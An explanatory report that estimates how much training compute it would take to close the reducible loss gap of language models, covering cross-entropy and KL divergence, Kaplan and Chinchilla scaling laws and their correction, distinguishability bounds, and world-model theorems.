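# How much compute it would take to close the remaining reducible loss of language models

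## Loss, its floor and the gap that training can close

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and training adjusts the model to lower this loss. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the words so far in a text do not fully determine the next one. Researchers call this minimum the irreducible loss, or the floor, and the loss above it the reducible loss, or the gap. Research since 2020 has found that the gap shrinks in a regular way as training compute increases, which makes it possible to estimate how much compute it would take to close the gap.

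### Tokens, probabilities and nats

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", after which a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones.

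The loss at one position is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is 0 when q = 1, 0.69 when q = 0.5 and 4.6 when q = 0.01. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens of held-out text, meaning text not used in training. This average is called cross-entropy in information theory, and some authors call it log-perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257-token vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats per token.

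As an invented example, suppose that 80% of writers who get as far as "The Earth revolves around the" continue with "sun", 10% with "same" and 10% with "centre". A half-trained model assigns its probability to these three words but spreads it too evenly.

| Next token | True share, p | Model's probability, q | Model's cost, ln(1/q) | Cost to a predictor that knows p, ln(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
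| sun | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| same | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.303 |
| centre | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.303 |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 0.832 | 0.639 |

The predictor in the last column uses the exact shares and has an average loss of 0.639 nats. The model's average loss is 0.832 nats, so further training could reduce it by at most 0.193 nats at this position. The model has a lower loss than the ideal predictor on "same" and "centre" because it overestimates the probability of both words, but its higher loss on "sun", which comes up eight times in ten, outweighs this on average.

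### Why the ideal predictor marks the floor

The split in the example holds for any source and any model. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, and sum over the vocabulary. Because ln(1/q) = ln(1/p) + ln(p/q),

Σ p ln(1/q) = Σ p ln(1/p) + Σ p ln(p/q).

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source, which doesn't depend on the model because it contains no q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, and reversing the sign gives Σ p ln(p/q) ≥ 0, with equality only when q = p for every token. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones, and the gap between a model's cross-entropy and that minimum is its KL divergence from the source.

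For running text, the identity holds at each position, and the loss is the average over positions. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventos and colleagues, 2026) takes this average over the context window, the stretch of earlier text that the model can see. If training succeeds, the average converges to the entropy of the text per token. Conditioning on more text never raises entropy, so a model with a longer window has a lower floor or the same one. The floor also depends on the kind of text and on the vocabulary used to split it into tokens, so there is no single floor for language.

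"Irreducible" here means irreducible by training. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the same identity for models that answer prompts, and attributes the floor to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. Some of this information exists and could go into the prompt, such as a user's style preferences or a programmer's codebase. Supplying it lowers the floor, which adding parameters or training data does not do. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) considers an omniscient algorithm, which knows the source perfectly but still incurs a loss equal to the entropy, and defines reducible error as the average KL divergence from that algorithm's predictions.

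Unlike in the example, nobody knows the true shares for real text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy to the many choices open to a human writer at each word, and notes that one would have to ask humans to learn how much of a model's loss on a given word is entropy and how much is excess. Researchers therefore estimate the floor indirectly, with considerable uncertainty.

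### Parameters, training tokens and compute

The size of a training run depends on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and D, the number of tokens of text the network learns from. Training compute, C, is the total amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

In a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive this rule by counting the operations needed for each token. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The rule leaves out some operations, including part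 of the work of comparing tokens within the context window. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's figure, so the error is small compared with the factors of ten and a hundred that matter for scaling.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 1,700 times larger. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a dense model of about 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens.

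The rule also implies a trade-off, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) spells out: for a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text. A run is compute-optimal when its split between N and D gives the lowest loss for its compute. To find that split, Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, the loss of an ideal generative process. The second term is the shortfall of a network that has only N parameters, even with perfect training, and the third is the shortfall that comes from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. Now fix C = 6ND and minimise. At the best split αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the two terms stay in constant proportion and shrink as the same power of compute. The law becomes

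L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β).

K sets the size of the gap, and γ, the compute exponent, sets how fast it shrinks. Majumdar derives a variant in which only the larger of the two shortfalls counts, because the scarcer resource limits the model. The best split then makes the shortfalls equal, and γ is the same. The general form is therefore less disputed than the coefficients, which are fitted to actual training runs and differ between teams.

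### A straight line for the gap, a curve for the loss

The term K·C^(−γ) is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the gap by a fixed factor. In an invented model family with a floor of 2.00 nats and γ ≈ 0.15, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gap (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
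| 10^18 | 0.80 | 2.80 | |
| 10^20 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 14.3% |
| 10^22 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 8.3% |
| 10^24 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 4.5% |
| 10^26 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.4% |

Taking logarithms of the gap gives ln(L − E) = ln K − γ ln C, which is a straight line with slope −γ on a log-log plot. The total loss has no constant slope on the same plot. Its slope is −γ times the gap's share of the total, so it flattens from −0.043 in the first row to −0.004 in the last. The total alone would suggest that training had nearly stopped working, although each hundredfold increase in compute still halves the gap. The absolute reductions do shrink, from 0.40 nats for the first hundredfold increase to 0.05 for the last, which is easy to overlook on the straight line. The line is straight only if the correct floor E has been subtracted.

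*What Lies Beneath the Curve?* avoids that difficulty by using data with a known floor. Its images come from generators whose probabilities can be computed exactly, so the best possible classifier is known and the floor doesn't have to be estimated from a fit. The reducible error followed a power law in dataset size and kept shrinking after the total loss had levelled off. One standard image architecture scaled cleanly, but the vision transformer stalled when data were scarce. Because the experiment used image classifiers, it supports the general form but gives no numbers for text.

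Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, had earlier fitted the same form to transformers, the usual network design for language models, trained on images, video and mathematics. They read the constant at which each curve levelled off as the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss as KL divergence. This reading assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the distribution exactly. If it could not, the fitted constant would also include error from the transformer design that scaling could not remove, and a model could reach the floor without modelling the distribution exactly.

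They also concluded that models with a billion parameters may be nearly perfect at modeling photographs reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. Their fit puts the floor at 3.12 nats per token, or about 600 nats for an image of 192 tokens, and the gap at that model size is roughly 4 nats per image. Even a small gap could matter, because when they retrained image models to classify photographs, the classification loss kept falling with model size even as the predictive loss approached its floor. They could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of language, even with data from the largest models of the time.

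### The claim under test

The size of the remaining gap is relevant to a family of theorems about optimal predictors and agents. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, uses that name for results about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection or machine-learning training will favour. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a predecessor, the good regulator theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth outlines a repaired version in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*. It concerns a system that compresses its observations into an internal model and uses the model later, when a further input determines its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the optimal model is equivalent to a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that the observations justify.

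A theorem of this kind describes the optimum, and a trained network falls short of it. Applying the theorem to the network requires assuming that scaling makes networks nearly optimal, and that nearly optimal is close enough for the theorem to apply. In the discussion of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter sketches how networks might become nearly optimal. Some subnetworks make close to optimal decisions, and training gives them more weight until they dominate. The commenter doesn't say how fast this would happen, so a network could keep approaching the optimum for as long as anyone trained it and still be well short of it at every affordable scale.

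Some newer theorems don't require exact optimality. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance, stays within a bound across a sufficiently diverse set of goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average. His bound on the error of the world model recoverable from the agent's choices has one part proportional to the average regret and another that shrinks as the test tasks get longer. So a small gap might be enough where the older results required none. But these theorems measure regret on goal-directed tasks, and deriving a regret bound from a loss in nats per token would require further argument.

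Experiments give the premise some support. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with the output of 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit tokens while moving between unseen states. An ideal Bayesian observer would track the probability of each unseen state. The researchers recovered those probabilities from the language models' internal activations, with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). However, these processes are far simpler than human writing, and finding the right probabilities inside a network does not show how close its output comes to the floor, especially on ordinary text.

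This report tests the claim that scaling will make language models "effectively optimal" within foreseeable budgets. If the gap follows K·C^(−γ), we can calculate how much compute that would take, because shrinking the gap by a given factor requires a fixed multiple of compute.

To calculate the compute needed, one first sets a target for the gap, then chooses a fitted scaling law and estimates the floor. One then calculates the compute for each halving of the gap until it reaches the target, checks whether the curve bends, and compares the total with the compute that money, energy and physics allow. The worked example is a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026, with targets of reducing its gap to one half (target A), one tenth (target B) and one thousandth (target C) of its original size.

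## How small a gap would count as "effectively optimal"

The claim that scaling will make language models "effectively optimal" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how much error the user can tolerate, and over how much text. A gap of 0.06 nats per token hardly matters for suggesting the next word on a phone, but it is about a thousand times too large for generating a thousand tokens that no test can distinguish from human writing.

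The three targets are fractions of the gap left by the 10^27 FLOP run, taken here as 0.06 nats per token, a round figure close to what fitted scaling laws suggest. Target A is half the gap, or 0.03 nats, and represents one ordinary step of progress. Target B is one tenth, or 0.006 nats. At that level, by one rough estimate, an expert reader would need a long article's worth of text to recognise the model. Target C is one thousandth, or 0.00006 nats, set so that no test of any kind should do much better than chance at recognising the model from 1,000 tokens.

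### How the gap adds up over a passage

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence between the model and the source adds up token by token. If the average gap is g nats per token, a passage of T tokens accumulates gT nats. At g = 0.06, one nat accumulates in 1/0.06 ≈ 17 tokens, or about twelve words. A passage of 1,000 tokens accumulates 60 nats, so the true source typically gives a human-written passage of that length about 10^26 times the probability the model does.

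Pinsker's inequality converts this sum into a limit on every possible test. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to any one set of passages. If a passage is equally likely to come from a human or from the model, the best possible test identifies its origin with probability 1/2 + TV/2. Pinsker's inequality states that

TV ≤ √(KL/2), which here is √(gT/2).

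For a single token at g = 0.06, TV is at most 0.17, so no test can be right more than 59% of the time. This limit rises to 85% once one nat has accumulated and to 100% after about 33 tokens, at which point it no longer constrains a test's accuracy.

| | Gap (nats per token) | Tokens per accumulated nat | Highest possible accuracy, 100 tokens | Highest possible accuracy, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
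| Starting point | 0.06 | 17 | no limit | no limit |
| Target A | 0.03 | 33 | no limit | no limit |
| Target B | 0.006 | 167 | 77% | no limit |
| Target C | 0.00006 | 16,667 | 53% | 59% |

"No limit" means only that the inequality allows a perfect test. Showing that a good test exists would take a separate argument. Target C gives the same 59% at 1,000 tokens as the starting gap gives at one token, because g is 1,000 times smaller and T is 1,000 times larger. Holding every test to 55% over 1,000 tokens would require a gap of 0.00002 nats, a third of target C. In general, halving the advantage over chance that a test is allowed requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size.

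The same limit applies to a stretch of text inside a longer document. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) analyzes a test that is given a genuine opening and then k more tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. Averaged over all positions in a document of n tokens, the test's advantage is at most √(k·KL/(2n)), where KL is the divergence for the whole document. Since KL = gn, where g is the gap per token, this bound equals √(kg/2), which doesn't depend on the document's length.

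Pinsker's inequality covers tests with unlimited computing power, which real checkers don't have. Cao and Vempala therefore also study tests that a recurrent neural network of limited size can run, reading tokens one at a time and carrying a memory forward. If such a test could recognise the model's output with advantage ε, using it to reweight that output would lower the loss by at least ε²/4k nats per token. So if a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. A model could therefore pass every test that a network of limited size can run and still have a positive gap.

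But although the size of the guaranteed network grows only polynomially in k, the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. One of the paper's examples suggests why some tasks need so much computation. An author can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write "The prime factors of ..." followed by the product and the two primes. A reader can check the answer by multiplication, but a model that predicts the text in order has to factor the product. For 1,000 tokens, the theorem gives no practical alternative to a very small gap.

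### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use the gap to calculate how much text a judge needs to recognise that the model wrote it. They developed the method at the research organisation Epoch AI, which calls it the direct approach. It is meant to estimate how much compute would be enough to train a model that could take over work such as scientific research.

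The method assumes that if a trained judge cannot tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can do what the scientist does, because any relevant defect would let the judge tell them apart. But a model might be able to do the work without passing for a human, just as a program can be excellent at Go without playing like a human. The resulting compute estimates are therefore upper bounds.

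Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a chess model. Most games are shorter, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

For an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, k-performance can be calculated from the gap g. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after every token by Bayes' rule. When the text is human, each token moves the log odds toward "human" by g nats on average. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats from the start. The judge stops on the wrong side one time in ten, so the average movement is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats, and the expected length is 1.76/g tokens. This is 29 tokens at g = 0.06, 59 at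 target A, 293 at target B and about 29,000 at target C.

Human judges are slower, which Barnett and Besiroglu model with a slowdown factor. This factor divides the weight a person gives each piece of evidence and so multiplies the number of tokens needed. Epoch AI later used a median slowdown of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. At the median, an expert would need about 1,600 tokens to recognise a model with a gap of 0.06 nats, 3,100 at target A and 16,000 at target B.

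The last input is the length of text over which the model has to pass. Epoch AI based it on the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, and gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean of that interval's endpoints is about 21,000 tokens. At that length, with the median slowdown, the gap has to fall to about 0.0044 nats, slightly below target B. With an ideal judge, it would have to fall to 0.00008 nats, close to target C. Most of the difference between targets B and C therefore depends on whether the judge is human or ideal.

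Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, reaching a gap of 0.0044 nats takes roughly 10^35 FLOP with the methods of that time. Epoch AI treated such figures as soft upper bounds and moved them two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which lowers 10^35 to about 10^32. Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gave a 57% chance of developing, by 2030, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The spread was very wide. Barnett and Besiroglu's original distribution even gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they had to correct it because no such AI had appeared.

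Much of the spread comes from the slowdown factor, which rests on an internal poll. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it by showing volunteers a text word by word until they were 90% sure of its origin, but Epoch AI still had no reliable data when it chose its values. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also questions whether the factor is constant. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, so the reviewer suggests that people also misread some of the evidence. Moreover, if an ideal judge would catch the model 53 times sooner than a human expert, the text contains detectable defects that experts miss, and we can infer that the model is competent only if those defects are unimportant.

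The derivation also treats language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same over time and that one long sample is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this is an approximation. The reviewer wonders whether it covers texts that report new scientific discoveries, since no training set contains future texts. This matters for a method aimed at automating research. The scaling law also came from internet text, not scientific papers.

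The reviewer expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue to hold. Barnett and Besiroglu think the choice of k may matter even more.

The gap is the average of ln(p/q) over human text, where p is the text's probability under the source and q is its probability under the model. In practice, the case that matters is a judge reading the model's own output. The relevant quantity is then the average of ln(q/p) over that output, which can be very different. A model that occasionally writes something no human would write may have a low loss, but a judge will recognise it as soon as this happens. A length calculated from the loss can therefore overestimate how much output the judge needs to read.

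### What optimality theorems require

Because a trained network always has a positive gap, only theorems that tolerate some regret can apply to it. For world models, several exist.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves one version of its result for exactly optimal agents and another for agents with some regret. The agent makes a decision, such as classifying an image, that does not itself change the environment. If it decides optimally after every one of a large set of changes to the environment, then for almost all such problems the exact causal model can be recovered from its decisions, meaning which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. The probabilities are calculated from the points where the agent's best choice switches as the mixture of changes varies.

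An agent with some regret switches decisions at slightly wrong points, which causes errors in the recovered probabilities. Richens and Everitt show that this error is zero at zero regret and grows in proportion to regret while regret is small. The recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for decisions with low regret. A near-optimal agent is therefore close enough to optimal here, provided that its regret stays low under every change in the set.

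In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues turn to agents that act on their environment over many steps. The agent's failure rate δ is its relative shortfall from the best achievable chance of success, and n is the largest number of subgoals in any goal it has to handle. Someone who can observe the agent's choices can recover the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

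√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error falls as the goals get longer, and even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if n is large enough. The bound is much weaker for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for a transition of probability 0.001 can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model, because even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

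*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, and to agents that see only part of their environment. The extension to random choices requires a failure rate below one half.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent can have a low failure rate on all goals. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. The table applies the three bounds to a transition of probability 0.5, with goals of up to 101 steps.

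| Largest error in the recovered probability | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General agents contain world models* (all goals) | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| Cifuentes (all goals, random choices allowed) | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.178 |
| Lu and colleagues (certified transitions only) | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.52 |

The bound for certified transitions is tightest when failures are rare, and it is useless at δ = 0.4. It also contains a term proportional to δ that longer goals don't reduce. So how close to optimal an agent has to be depends on which theorem one wants to apply.

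A language model's loss yields a failure rate for these theorems only under strong assumptions. Suppose an agent asks a language model what would follow from each plan over the next T tokens, and picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of success. If each prediction is off by at most TV, the chosen plan's chance of success is at most 2·TV, or √(2gT), below that of the best plan. At target C and T = 100, the shortfall is at most 11 percentage points. At target B, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it is useless. The calculation also requires the gap to be equally small for every plan, including plans that human text rarely describes, and a low average loss does not guarantee that.

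Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound gave no useful guarantee. The world model recovered from the agents was still accurate on average, and its error fell with goal length at about the rate the theorem predicts. But the environment was tiny, and a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about transitions the agent learned badly.

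### Rare errors inside a small average

An average gap of 0.06 nats per token can mean a shortfall of 0.06 nats on every token, or of 6 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. In the second case, the model gives those tokens about 1/400 of the probability that an ideal predictor would. If they are the doses in a set of prescriptions, the model is dangerous, even though it has the same loss as a model with slightly odd word choice throughout. At target C, such misses could still occur once in every 100,000 tokens.

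Outright errors can add even less to the loss. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at each position, it has a probability ε of writing a token that no human would write there. This raises its loss by −ln(1 − ε), which is nearly equal to ε when ε is small. A gap of 0.06 nats therefore allows one such error in about 17 tokens, and target C allows one in about 17,000. At target C, about 6% of the model's 1,000-token passages would contain a blatant error. The model would still be nearly indistinguishable from human writers in the statistical sense, because the other 94% of its passages are flawless and the best test would identify a passage's source only 53% of the time.

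The reviewer of the direct approach raised a similar case, in which a model's output is almost always convincing but occasionally has clear tells, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The reviewer did not expect such tells to change the compute estimates much. That may be right, but the tells still matter a good deal to anyone relying on the model's work.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have a low loss on a particular text and still get the answer wrong. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. For a broad class of transformers, the paper shows that if the model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with near certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. In a long enough string, changing one bit barely affects the network's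 output. The model therefore gives almost the same output for a row of zeros ending in a one as for a row of only zeros, and gets the last bit wrong. This barely raises the loss, which is averaged over the whole string. If the model gives the correct last bit a probability of 1%, the loss on that bit is 4.6 nats, which adds about 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

They tested this on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the altered string correctly fell sharply, while the altered string's loss approached that of the string of zeros. The results for Gemma were noisier but followed the same trend. Training does little to correct these errors because its updates shrink along with the loss. The proof shows that such strings exist, but not how often ordinary text contains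 anything like them.

Averaging is only part of the problem, because the loss also mixes accuracy with confidence. On a two-way choice, a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.47 nats. A second model that is right 85% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 85% has a loss of 0.42 nats. The second model is less accurate but closer to the floor, because the loss heavily penalizes the first model's overconfident mistakes. Veličković and colleagues therefore doubt that averaging over fewer, more important tokens, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025 for long documents, would fully solve the problem.

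How much a rare error matters depends on the task. Majumdar considers outputs where each token has a probability of at least ε of making the whole output unacceptable. The probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most e^(−εL). If ε is 0.001, at most 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be acceptable. ε also includes the task's ambiguity, so even an ideal predictor may fail to match a particular reference answer.

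How small the gap must be depends heavily on what counts as acceptable output. Many different programs can pass the same test suite, and most dependencies in code are local, so a checker can find an error near where it occurs and correct it before it spreads. In a poem, a word may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet, so checking the opening can't establish that the word is right. A programmer with a good test suite can therefore tolerate a larger gap than someone who needs long text to be right on the first attempt.

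## Which fitted law to use: Kaplan, Chinchilla and their corrections

The compute needed to reach a given gap depends mostly on the compute exponent γ, and published fits disagree about its value. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.05 in 2020. The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 give 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected those coefficients, which raises the exponent to 0.178. Even the small difference between the last two values matters, because halving the gap takes about 88 times the compute at 0.155 and 49 times at 0.178.

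### Kaplan's law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. Most runs followed the same schedule of 250,000 updates with a batch size of about 524,000 tokens, which is the amount of text the network processes between updates. When a model had the best size for its compute, its loss followed

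L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The runs as actually trained gave an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch, which wastes less, and arrived at 0.050. They recommend the adjusted figure for predictions.

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the total loss and is not comparable with γ, which describes the gap. The two laws can still agree over a limited range. At 10^20 FLOP, a budget within reach of Kaplan's larger runs, the total loss under the corrected Chinchilla law falls with a local exponent of 0.051, while the gap shrinks with an exponent of 0.178.

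The formula fails far outside that range. For a run of 10^27 FLOP it gives a loss of 1.18 nats per token, well below either floor in the Chinchilla fits (1.69 and 1.82 nats), though differences in text and vocabulary make the comparison rough. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law for compute to break down at a much smaller scale. Because the recommended amount of data grows so slowly, that law eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for dataset size allows. The two laws start to conflict at about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which is about a thousandth of the compute in a 10^27 FLOP run.

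Kaplan et al. found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A tenfold increase in compute should therefore go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. At 10^27 FLOP, this would mean about 190 trillion parameters and roughly one trillion tokens.

This preference for size seems to conflict with two of their other results. The loss fell as N^(−0.076) when only parameters were scarce and as D^(−0.095) when only data were scarce, which suggests that adding data helps more. Kaplan and colleagues derived their advice from another equation, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters and the number of updates. In that equation, the excess loss from too few updates shrinks quickly, with an exponent of 0.76, so a little more training removes most of it and most of any extra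 compute should go into size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the preference to compute, rather than data, being the constraint. That cannot be the reason, because doubling N and doubling D require the same compute under C = 6ND.

### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and data.

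In one method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (the Chinchilla paper) trains each size of model for four different lengths of time and uses the training curves to find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

Another Chinchilla method compares models trained with equal compute. Researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and plotted final loss against size. At each budget, loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a smaller model lacks capacity and a larger one is trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to the points for each budget and took its minimum as the best size. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in such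 parabola fits.

The parametric method fits the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses at once. The published result was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

In this fit, the best model size grows as C^0.46, where C is training compute. The fit minimised the Huber loss, a measure of error that limits the influence of runs far from the curve.

All three methods therefore imply that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. In their smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, the optimal size under Kaplan's law.

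These tests support the allocation but provide little evidence about γ. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), so a depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. If α and β were both 0.2, or both 0.4, a would be 0.5 either way, but γ would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Two fits that split a budget identically can therefore differ by a factor of 32 in the compute needed to halve the gap. The parametric method, which is the one that went wrong, is the only one of the three that estimates γ.

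### The error in the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart. Each point's position gave the compute and model size, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

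The published formula fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. The first is that Hoffmann and colleagues' paper rounds β to 0.28, whereas its source files contain the value 0.2849. The formula raises the number of tokens to this power, so even this small difference makes the data term 13% too large at 10^11 tokens.

The other reason was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs when they should have added them, and the resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of Besiroglu and colleagues' paper appeared.

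| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (nats) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The approximate 95% intervals, two standard errors either side of each estimate, are 0.31 to 0.39 for α, 0.33 to 0.41 for β, and 1.76 to 1.88 nats for the floor, E. The original values of β and E fall outside these intervals. B is very uncertain because a higher B can offset a higher β over the range of the data.

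The early stop also explains why the original paper's intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80% interval is about 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the fit with more exact readings of the chart and got an interval about 0.045 wide around a central value of 0.50. The two extractions make a copying error unlikely, but they are not independent evidence about language models because they use the same chart.

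The correction also removed a contradiction within the original paper. For a run of Chinchilla's size, the uncorrected formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods recommend about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20. At 10^26 FLOP or more, though, the data are consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

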